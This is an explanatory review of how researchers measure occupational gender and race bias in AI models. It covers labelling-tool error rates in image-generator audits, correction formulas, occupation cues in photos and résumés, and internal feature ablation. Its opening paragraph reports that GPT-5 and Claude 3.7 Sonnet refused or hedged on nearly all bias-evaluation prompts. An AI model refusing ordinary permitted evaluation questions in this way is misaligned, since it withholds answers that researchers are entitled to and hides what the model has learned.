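For newer models, refusals are a more immediate obstacle. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) tested a sample of 300 YGap-type prompts. GPT-5 declined to answer or said it was unsure 97 percent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 98 percent of the time. A model that almost never answers "Yes" will have a YGap close to zero whatever it has learned about men and women.

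An alternative is to attach a photograph of a face, present it as the user's own, and ask for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the 20 models refused, and all of them gave characters different jobs depending on the user's apparent gender. On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference in jobs was 19 for GPT-5 and 72 for InternVL3.5-14B.

Close-up photographs of faces show little of a person's uniform or workplace, so this design should reduce confounding by occupation. The researchers' check of that advantage is less convincing. When they switched from close-up faces to everyday photographs, the vocabulary of InternVL3-14B's stories changed less than that of its image descriptions. Descriptions, unlike stories, have to mention what is in the picture, so this result was likely regardless of the model's biases. The check did not measure whether the gender gap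 stayed the same.

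## What goes wrong when a classifier counts demographic groups in generated pictures of jobs?

To test whether an image generator stereotypes jobs, researchers usually ask it for pictures of people in those jobs and have another model label each person's gender or race. If the job shown influences those labels, the generator can appear more stereotyped than it is. The best current tools make too few gender errors on clear faces for this to matter much. The risk is greater for race, for tools that analyze the whole picture, and for workers whose faces are small or covered.

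### The usual audit

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, and generated 100 pictures of each. To label the pictures, they took portraits of people who had reported their own gender and race, and averaged the portraits' CLIP vectors for each of two genders and three races. They then gave each generated picture the gender and the race whose average vector was closest to its own.

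They compared the resulting shares with US labour statistics for 2021. The method labelled every pictured nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant a woman. It labelled 99 percent of the pictured software developers white, compared with 56 percent of real American developers.

*Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers. Of these, 32 covered gender, and 23 of those 32 looked at occupations. Eight of the papers labelled people by using CLIP to compare each picture with captions. Others used the face classifier FairFace, generative vision-language models such as BLIP-2, or human annotators.

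For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, a larger audit from September 2026, Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion. DeepFace, another face classifier, labelled 76.4 percent of the people as men. Even in the ten occupations that the researchers classed as historically female, it labelled 57.6 percent as men.

### What the labelling tools can see

FairFace and DeepFace normally work on a cropped face, which leaves little of the uniform and almost none of the workplace. DeepFace also has a setting that doesn't require a face. With that setting, it analyses the whole picture when it finds no face, so it would have to infer a masked welder's gender from the rest of the picture. Gupta and Brown used this setting, but they report that DeepFace detected a face in every picture. If so, the setting made no difference.

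CLIP usually receives the whole picture, so scrubs or a hospital ward can affect its label. Bianchi and colleagues reduced this risk by asking for "the face of" a worker, since a plain "photo of a nurse" would show more clothing. Clothing could still have affected some of their results. CLIP labeled most of their cooks non-white and most of their chefs white, although in reality a larger share of cooks than chefs are white. The generator may have drawn cooks and chefs as different races, or CLIP may have responded to their clothes, and the method cannot separate the two.

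Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to interpret prompts. If CLIP associates nurses with women, the association could influence both the picture and its label.

Generative VLMs also process the whole picture, but an evaluator can specify which person to label. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose one for *BiasIG*, a benchmark for image generators, for this reason, arguing that conventional face classifiers cannot distinguish the main subject from people in the background. An evaluator may therefore have to use a model that is more exposed to occupation cues in order to label the right person.

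### The error formula

Let p be the true share of women in the pictures of a job. Generated figures have no gender identity, so "true" here means the gender that people would perceive from the face alone. Let s be the share of these women whom the tool labels as women, and f the share of men whom it labels as women. The tool then reports this share of women:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 30 percent of the engineers an image generator draws are women, and the classifier labels 90 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men as women. The measured share of women is then 27.7 percent. If hard hats and workshops in the pictures cause the classifier to label only 60 percent of the women as women, the measured share falls to 18.7 percent, even though the generator has drawn just as many women.

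An evaluator who knows the error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

For the engineers, this gives (18.7 − 1) ÷ (60 − 1), or 30 percent. The correction becomes unreliable when s and f are close, because a small error in q then causes a large error in p.

The same reasoning applies to race, with more categories. The reported share for each label is the sum, over all groups, of the group's true share multiplied by the rate at which the tool gives its members that label. Four groups give four equations, which the evaluator can solve together for the true shares.

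### Why each job needs its own error rates

A tool that relies on occupation makes different mistakes in different jobs. Suppose 85 percent of the same generator's nurses and 30 percent of its engineers are women. If the tool labels 99 percent of the female nurses and 30 percent of the male nurses as women, it reports that about 89 percent of nurses are women, compared with 19 percent of engineers. The reported difference between the two jobs is then 70 percentage points instead of 55, and an evaluator would wrongly attribute the extra 15 points to the generator.

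Correcting with average error rates makes this worse. If the audit has 1,000 pictures of each job, the tool labels 88.8 percent of all the women and 6.1 percent of all the men as women. Putting these averages into the formula gives 15 percent women among engineers and almost 100 percent among nurses. The corrected difference is 85 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected one. The tool's overall accuracy is 91 percent, so the evaluator might have thought it was good enough.

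Measuring s within a job can be difficult if the generator draws few women doing it. With 30 women to check, an estimate of 60 percent is uncertain by about 18 points either way. An alternative is to have people check a random sample of the pictures that the tool labelled "woman" and another of those it labelled "man":

p = q × (share of "woman" labels that are correct) + (1 − q) × (share of "man" labels that are wrong)

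Among the engineers, 96.3 percent of the "woman" labels are correct and 14.8 percent of the "man" labels are wrong, which again gives 30 percent women. These shares depend on how many women the generator drew, so the evaluator has to measure them separately for each generator and job.

### How accurate the tools are on generated people

Two studies from 2026 tested labelling tools on generated pictures. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön prompted two image generators for groups such as "three Black women", kept the pictures with the right number of detectable faces, and cropped out 1,832 faces. They counted a label as correct if it matched the prompt. Luo and colleagues used 1,000 pictures and had ten annotators label the main person in each. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

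| Tool | Input | Gender | Race | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Face crop | 99.7 | 95.7 | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| CLIP | Face crop | 99.9 | 95.3 | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| DeepFace | Face crop | 92.7 | 87.7 | Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön |
| CLIP | Picture | 87.2 | 71.4 | Luo and colleagues |
| BLIP-2 | Picture | 97.4 | 77.1 | Luo and colleagues |
| InternVL | Picture | 100 | 74.3 | Luo and colleagues |
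| InternVL, fine-tuned on faces | Picture | 100 | 98.6 | Luo and colleagues |

If FairFace is equally accurate for men and women, it would classify 30.1 percent of people as women when the true share is 30 percent. As long as it makes so few errors, no shortcut could distort the count much.

That reassurance applies only to pictures like those in the test. The example prompt names no job, the face detector had already removed the hardest pictures, and the study reports only overall accuracy. CLIP did far better on face crops than in Luo and colleagues' test. Cropping may explain part of the difference, but the pictures also differed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the surroundings mislead CLIP.

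Luo and colleagues' annotators presumably saw the clothes and setting as well as the face. Clothing that suggests status can lead people to mislabel a person, so the annotators' labels could share some of the tools' mistakes.

Even an accurate tool can miscount a rare group. Suppose 2 percent of the people in a set of pictures are Black, and the tool labels 95 percent of them correctly but also labels 1.5 percent of everyone else as Black. Its count would be 3.4 percent, because a small error rate among the other 98 percent of people adds many false labels.

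Most of these tests also leave out Hispanic people. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön dropped the category because classifiers confuse it with others, and Luo and colleagues dropped it because it covers people of varied appearance. Bianchi and colleagues' method offered only White, Black and Asian, so it labeled Hispanic-looking workers as one of those three. These tests therefore cannot show whether a generator exaggerates the large Hispanic share of construction laborers.

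### Harder pictures

Wan and colleagues report that an earlier study by two of them found BLIP-2 unreliable at classifying gender in complicated pictures, such as those showing several people. Some of these failures may come from labelling the wrong person rather than from inferring gender from the job, as with CLIP on VisoGender's two-person photographs.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,831 scenes, gives further evidence that context can mislead a VLM. Two VLMs, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated how stereotypical each generated picture was, from 0 to 5. One picture came from a prompt for a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. Twelve human raters gave it an average of 0.42, but both VLMs gave it 4, apparently because they treated the trophies as a masculine cue.

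This case is only indirectly relevant to counting, because trophies are not an occupation cue and a VLM could recognise the woman correctly but still rate the room as stereotypical. Context also sometimes influenced people more than the model. One picture showed someone driving a golf cart to help a guest at a resort, and human raters scored it 4.25 for racial stereotyping while Qwen3-VL scored it 0.

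Such extreme disagreements seem to be uncommon. Across 100 scenes, the VLMs' ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.76 and 0.78, and at 0.89 and 0.85 in the scenes about gender. But Qwen3-VL ranked the stereotypical and counter-stereotypical pictures in the opposite order from the human raters in 12 scenes, and Gemma-4 did so in 16.

IMPLICIT-Bench also shows that a prompt is not a reliable label for the picture it produces. Given the prompt "a woman mover helping with relocation", the generator Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture that Dai and colleagues sampled. An evaluator who assumed these pictures showed women would count a classifier's correct "man" labels as errors, and the estimate of s would be far too low. Evaluators therefore need people to check the faces, especially for jobs with strong stereotypes.

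Discarding pictures that the classifier is unsure about can distort the count, just as dropping refusals can. Suppose a generator draws 300 women and 700 men as welders. If the classifier is confident about half of the women and 80 percent of the men, and the evaluator discards the rest, 150 women and 560 men remain. The share of women falls from 30 to 21 percent. Evaluators can check for this by having people label a sample of the discarded pictures for each job.

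### When a gap is too large to be a labelling error

Gupta and Brown argue that classifier errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their results. To support this, one of them labelled 50 of the pictures and agreed with DeepFace on 48. Fifty pictures across 20 occupations is only two or three per job, too few to show whether the errors depend on the job.

The error formula supports their argument for the overall figure. If half the people were really women, DeepFace could have reported 23.6 percent women only if it recognised no more than 47 percent of them, even if it never labelled a man as a woman. The validation results don't suggest errors that large.

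Gupta and Brown's finding that men are the majority even in historically female jobs is less secure. DeepFace mislabelled the gender of 7.3 percent of the faces in Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön's test. If half of the test faces were women and every error was a woman labelled as a man, DeepFace would report 57.3 percent men in an evenly split set of pictures. Gupta and Brown found 57.6 percent. In this worst case, the true split in those jobs could be about even.

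A comparison with the workforce is safer. Women hold an average of 81 percent of the jobs in that group, by the figures that Gupta and Brown use. DeepFace would have had to misclassify almost half of the women to turn 81 percent into the 42.4 percent it reported. A shortcut based on occupation probably doesn't explain the gap either, because it should make the tool label more nurses and receptionists as women. A general tendency to label people as men would lower the figure, but it would have to be very strong to lower it this much.

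The reference figure can also be wrong. Gupta and Brown used 46 percent as the share of women among cleaners, averaging janitors (about 29 percent) and housekeeping cleaners (about 89 percent). The size of the gap depends on which of these jobs the generator drew.

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (February 2026), Wei, Gulati and colleagues make a similar argument with better validation, although they studied emotions instead of jobs. They generated 56,000 faces with eight models, using prompts such as "a sad person" and a neutral version. In the neutral pictures, FairFace labelled an average of 1.3 percent of faces as young Black women. The expected share is 5.3 percent, based on the world's population and assuming that age, gender and race are independent. They argue that known classifier errors are too small to explain the difference.

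The formula again supports them. FairFace would have had to recognise only a quarter of the young Black women, but on real portraits it identified gender correctly 97 percent of the time and race 90 percent of the time.

Wei and colleagues also tested FairFace separately on 4,000 generated faces for each emotion, and found that it recognised at least 97 percent of both men and women for every emotion. An audit of jobs could test the tool on each occupation in the same way. It would also need to examine the pictures without a detectable face, which Wei and colleagues replaced. In their study these were most common for "fearful", because several generators drew people covering their faces with their hands. Masks and helmets could cause the same problem for surgeons and firefighters.

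### Captions that state gender

A comparison between generated pictures and training data can mislead even when every label is correct. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalances in the pictures it learned from. They used 62 occupations and measured how far the share of women lay from 50 percent:

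amplification = |share of women in generated pictures − 50| − |share of women in training pictures − 50|

Average amplification in the generated pictures was 12.6 percentage points, measured against a random sample of training pictures whose captions named the job. But 59.5 percent of those captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never did.

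Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68 percent of the captions for women stated their gender, compared with 30 percent for men. Suppose 20 of every 100 mechanics in the training pictures are women. Removing the pictures whose captions state gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women make up about 10 percent of those left. A generator that draws 10 percent women for the prompt "a mechanic" matches the training pictures whose captions, like the prompt, don't state gender. But it appears to amplify the bias by 10 percentage points if it is compared with all the training pictures.

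Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike in several ways:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

Matching the wording helped partly because a job title can mean different things. Captions containing "president" often referred to the head of a company or club, while the generator drew heads of state.

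The last figure in the table understates the generator's amplification. Many of those prompts stated a gender, and the generator drew the stated gender 98 percent of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions that did not state a gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate but still much smaller than 12.57.

The finding explains much of the apparent amplification, but the pictures are still unbalanced. Someone who types "a photo of a mechanic" still gets mostly men. The finding also does not contradict Bianchi and colleagues, who compared their pictures with the workforce rather than with the training data.

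Labelling errors could also affect these results, because Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label both the training pictures and the generated ones. They kept only pictures with a single detected face and a gender probability of at least 0.9. CLIP's errors cancel out only if they are equally common in both sets. If CLIP missed a larger share of female engineers in varied web photographs than in generated portraits, the training data would look more male than they were, and the study would underestimate amplification.

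## Can occupation be removed without removing gender or race as well?

Occupation can usually be removed only in part. An evaluator can delete a job title or cover a uniform, but a person's job and gender both leave traces in the wording of a biography and the background of a photograph. A model can use those traces unless the evaluator deletes them too, but deleting too much removes the direct evidence that the test is supposed to measure.

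### Traces in photographs

For *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, researchers trained an image classifier to distinguish photographs labelled "female" from those labelled "male". They then trained it again on versions of the same photographs that contained less and less. They scored each version by its AUC, the probability that the classifier rates a random picture of a woman as more "female" than a random picture of a man. Chance is 50 percent. These are the results for MSCOCO:

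| What the classifier could see | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The person's outline, filled in white, on a black background | 74.8 |
| The scene, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0 |
| The average amounts of red, green and blue | 58.0 |

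Even the three numbers for a picture's average colour helped predict gender. The researchers suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. In Open Images, the AUC was 59.1 percent using average colour and 63.0 percent using the scene with the person covered.

These findings are about colour, pose and background in general, since most of the photographs show everyday life rather than work. But workplaces have typical colours and poses too. An evaluator who paints over the equipment in a photo of a hospital ward still leaves the pale walls and a figure bending over a bed visible.

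The researchers trained a new classifier for each kind of alteration, so the table shows how much information about gender remained in the pictures, though an existing VLM might use less of it. Removing the whole background lowered the AUC by less than one point (first two rows). An evaluator can therefore remove the workplace from photographs like these and keep nearly all the direct evidence of gender, although the person's clothes remain.

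### Traces in biographies

Researchers have also tried removing gender from a text instead and leaving the job. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. They removed the opening sentence, which names the job, and trained three kinds of text classifier to predict the job from the rest. They did this once with every remaining word and once without the person's first name and 11 words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs".

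For each job, they calculated how much more often the classifier recognised it for women than for men. With all the words present, this gap was larger in jobs with a larger share of women, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. After the deletions the gaps shrank, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

The remaining gaps can make a minority look smaller than it is. Suppose 15 percent of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 55 percent of the female surgeons and 70 percent of the male ones. Women would make up only about 12 percent of the surgeons it recognises.

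De-Arteaga and colleagues compare the deletions to the curtain that orchestras use in blind auditions. The jury can't see the candidates but can still hear their shoes, so some orchestras put down a carpet as well.

Some of the remaining gender cues may have been fairly obvious, since the list of deleted words did not include words such as "wife" or "mother". Men and women in the same occupation may also have different specialities, which would make their biographies differ even if everyone wrote in the same style. These explanations are hard to separate using real biographies, because nobody controlled who had which career.

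### Traces in generated résumés

Generated résumés let researchers control which names appear with which qualifications. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with the same 40 names: 10 German male, 10 German female, 10 Turkish male and 10 Turkish female. The qualifications in a profile therefore could not indicate the person's gender or ethnicity.

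Each model wrote 1,200 résumés in German. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and merged the male and female forms of job titles, such as "Berater" and "Beraterin" (consultant). They trained a simple classifier to predict the gender and ethnicity of the deleted name from the remaining words, and tested it on résumés that were not used in training. The table shows its accuracy in percent, where chance is 50.

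| Model that wrote the résumés | Male or female name | German or Turkish name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 50.0 |

For GPT-4o-mini, the classifier needed only about five words on average to predict gender. The most useful was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which all three models used more for women. GPT-4o-mini's résumés for men more often used a gendered form, "Fachmann" or "Fachfrau". The clean-up merged those two forms into "Fach-mann/-frau" but left "Fachkraft" unchanged, so the choice between the merged form and "Fachkraft" still revealed gender. Replacing all three with one word would remove this clue, although the classifier might find others.

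The contrast with ethnicity may partly reflect the method. The researchers chose the simplest classifier that performed about as well as the best one, and for ethnicity it often used only one or two words. A more flexible classifier might have found more signs of ethnicity, since some of the résumés listed Turkish as the person's mother tongue. The largest Qwen model also leaked slightly more, at 56.6 percent. The test compared German with Turkish names, so it is only a rough guide to race as American datasets classify it.

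German grammar could explain some of the difference, because a writer often has to choose a male or female noun for a person but never has to choose one that shows whether the person is German or Turkish. Grammar can't fully explain the gender leakage, though, since similar leakage occurs in English.

The English evidence comes from *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026. Six models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and the researchers randomly assigned the gender stated in each prompt. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier identified the intended gender with 81 percent accuracy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). Because gender was randomly assigned, the classifier could not have inferred it from occupation and must have relied on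 differences in how the models wrote about men and women.

According to a Russian news report, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), six fairly recent models (Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2) more often described women than men as friendly and willing to help colleagues. Leininger and colleagues used established word lists to look for this kind of difference in the German résumés and found no consistent pattern. A filter built to remove traces of gender in one language may therefore miss those in another.

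In the experiment's 2024 registration, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass also planned prompts that did not state a gender. Comparing the résumés from these prompts with those from prompts that did could show whether a model changes its usual wording for women, for men or for both.

These results suggest that the timing of deletion matters. Suppose one model describes a photograph and a second model classifies the person's gender from the description. Deleting "nurse" from the finished description may be too late, because the job could already have led the first model to write "caring" instead of "efficient". The evaluator would need to remove cues to occupation from the photograph before the first model describes it.

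### Averaging can remove gender too

An evaluator can also try to remove occupation by averaging a result over many jobs. In the same experiment, this also removed most of the effect of gender, and the average difference between the models' résumé scores for men and women was close to zero. But in occupations where fewer than 10 percent of workers are women, women's scores were about 2.7 percent lower than men's, and where more than 80 percent are women, they were higher by a similar amount. In the occupations with under 10 percent women, women were also 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass a simulated first screening.

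Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, points out in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that a system can look fair on average without being fair in any particular profession. He also notes that instructions did not help much, since asking the models to be neutral had almost no effect and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20 percent.

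These scores are for job suitability rather than demographic classification, but if scrubs and overalls shift a gender label in opposite directions, those effects could cancel out in the same way.

### Is it still "the same person" in another job?

Every method so far assumes that gender and occupation are separate things, so that one can change while the other stays fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, question this kind of assumption. They were writing about causal models of discrimination. Applied to occupation, their argument runs roughly as follows:

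1. To measure the effect of a job separately from the effect of gender, a test must change one and hold the other fixed.
2. This is possible only if neither is part of the other. For example, nobody can change how a bishop moves in chess and still have a bishop, because moving diagonally is part of what a bishop is.
3. Gender is a social category. What it is to be a woman in a given society consists partly of roles and expectations, including ideas about which work suits women.
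4. The connection between gender and work is therefore partly a matter of what gender is, and only partly a matter of cause and effect.
5. So a picture of "the same man, but as a nurse" does not change the job while leaving his gender as it was. It also changes his position in relation to what people expect of men.

The argument applies to race as well. The guest at the Cosmos Club took John Hope Franklin for an attendant. On this view, the expectation that Black men would serve was part of what race meant in that club, so his race was not a separate thing that could have caused her to expect a servant.

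Someone who thinks gender is a matter of biology or of identity will reject the third premise. Others could accept that ideas about work are part of gender as a category but deny that any one person's job is part of their gender. A woman who retrains as an electrician is still a woman, so it seems her gender can stay the same while her job changes. A defender of the argument could answer that she now occupies a different social position, as a woman in a "man's job", and that people respond to this position.

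An evaluator can avoid most of this dispute, because testing how a VLM responds to pixels and text requires no theory of gender. If an evaluator replaces overalls with scrubs in an image without changing any pixel of the face, and the model's label changes from "man" to "woman", then the change of clothes caused the change in label.

That reply works well for counterfactual pairs, but it supports only modest conclusions. It does not justify attributing any gap that remains after removing job cues to "gender itself". It also does not settle what counts as direct evidence, since long hair and make-up are social conventions, much as scrubs are. A skirt in an airline uniform is an occupation cue, but an observer would also use it to recognise a woman without knowing her job.

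*Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* raises a similar concern based on its experiments. If average colour is enough to predict the label, the researchers argue, we should ask what a model's "gender" prediction refers to. The safest response is to describe the change precisely. An evaluator can defend the claim that "replacing the airline skirt with trousers changed 12 percent of the labels", whereas "occupation changed 12 percent of the labels" assumes that the skirt indicates the job and not the wearer's gender.

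### Removing too much

In statistics, over-adjustment means controlling for a variable that carries part of the effect under study. In a recognition test, it happens when a mask meant to hide the uniform also hides the person's hair, build or skin.

Over-adjustment can make the shortcut look stronger. Suppose a man is wearing scrubs and a surgical cap, and a model starts with even odds of "man" and "woman". The outfit multiplies the odds of "woman" by 7, while his face and build favour "man" by 100 to 1, so the model gives "woman" a probability of about 7 percent. Now suppose a mask covers his body and most of his face but leaves the cap. The cap multiplies the odds of "woman" by 3, and what is still visible of his face and build favours "man" by only 2 to 1, so the probability of "woman" rises to 60 percent. The label flips because the mask weakened the occupation cue but removed almost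 all of the direct evidence of gender.

Masking can also make the shortcut seem to disappear. If a mask hides so much that the model answers "man" for everybody, its accuracy in every job is 100 percent for men and zero for women. The congruence effect is then exactly zero, as it would be for a model that recognised everyone correctly. An evaluator who reports only the congruence effect could conclude that the mask fixed the problem when it actually hid the information needed to recognise gender, so the accuracy for each group has to be reported too.

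Automatic methods have the same difficulty. Some researchers train one network to obscure the parts of an image that a second network uses to predict gender. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* examined one popular method and found that 76.8 percent of the information the method removed came from the scene rather than the person. A similar tool for removing occupation might cover faces and hair, because if most nurses in the photographs are women, a woman's face helps predict that she is a nurse.

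The researchers conclude that removing every such trace from these datasets is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects. They recommend leaving the images unchanged, reporting results separately for each group, and using training methods that account for differences between groups.

### Removing the association inside the model

Another option is to leave the input alone and change the model. Shan and Mueller, in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (December 2025), tested whether a language model can lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise the gender or race associated with a name. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters. The experiment went as follows:

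1. Ask the model to match names with a gender or race. These questions have conventional right answers, so they measure recognition.
2. Ask it to match professions with a gender or race. A profession does not determine either, so a consistent preference for one group measures bias.
3. Break the model's internal activity into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes the activity at each moment as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a topic or a type of word.
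4. Find the features behind the biased answers. One method, attribution, estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer. Another looks for features whose activity is correlated with a particular group.
5. Ablate those features, which means setting them to zero while the model runs, and ask both sets of questions again.

If the model used the same features for names and professions, removing the bias should also have reduced its accuracy on names. For gender, bias fell by 6.1 percent and accuracy rose by 0.8 percent. For race, bias fell by 34.2 percent and accuracy fell by 2.1 percent.

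Other methods were less successful, and some made racial bias worse. The best method also depended on the task. In a third set of questions, about education levels, removing features chosen by correlation worked better, while removing those chosen by attribution increased the bias. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that a method will work for another cue or category because it works for professions and gender.

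The result for race is fairly good evidence that the two abilities are at least partly separate, because a third of the bias disappeared with a small loss in recognition. Some of the remaining two-thirds may depend on features the model also needs for names.

The result for gender is much weaker, because the ablation removed so little. Even if names and professions did rely on one shared mechanism, weakening it by 6 percent might hardly have changed accuracy on names, because a name such as "Elizabeth" is such strong evidence that the model would still answer correctly. The probabilities behind the answers would be a more sensitive test than accuracy. Finding features with the opposite effect, whose removal lowers accuracy on names but leaves the stereotypes about professions unchanged, would also help. Brain researchers look for the same pair of results before they conclude that two abilities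 are separate.

Gemma also received only text in this experiment, so the name and the profession were both words. A VLM has to recognise gender from a face, often with a uniform directly below it in the same image. The features for gender and profession could be easier to separate in images than in text, or more entangled. The earlier intervention in Qwen2-VL does not show which, because it removed a general difference between male and female words, and "female" answers fell for pilots as well as nurses.

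A closer equivalent would be to find features that respond to scrubs when no person is visible, then ablate them while the model classifies pictures of people. If the model then made fewer mistakes about male nurses and was just as accurate on faces without a uniform, it would have lost the occupation cue and kept its ability to recognise gender, though race would need a separate test.
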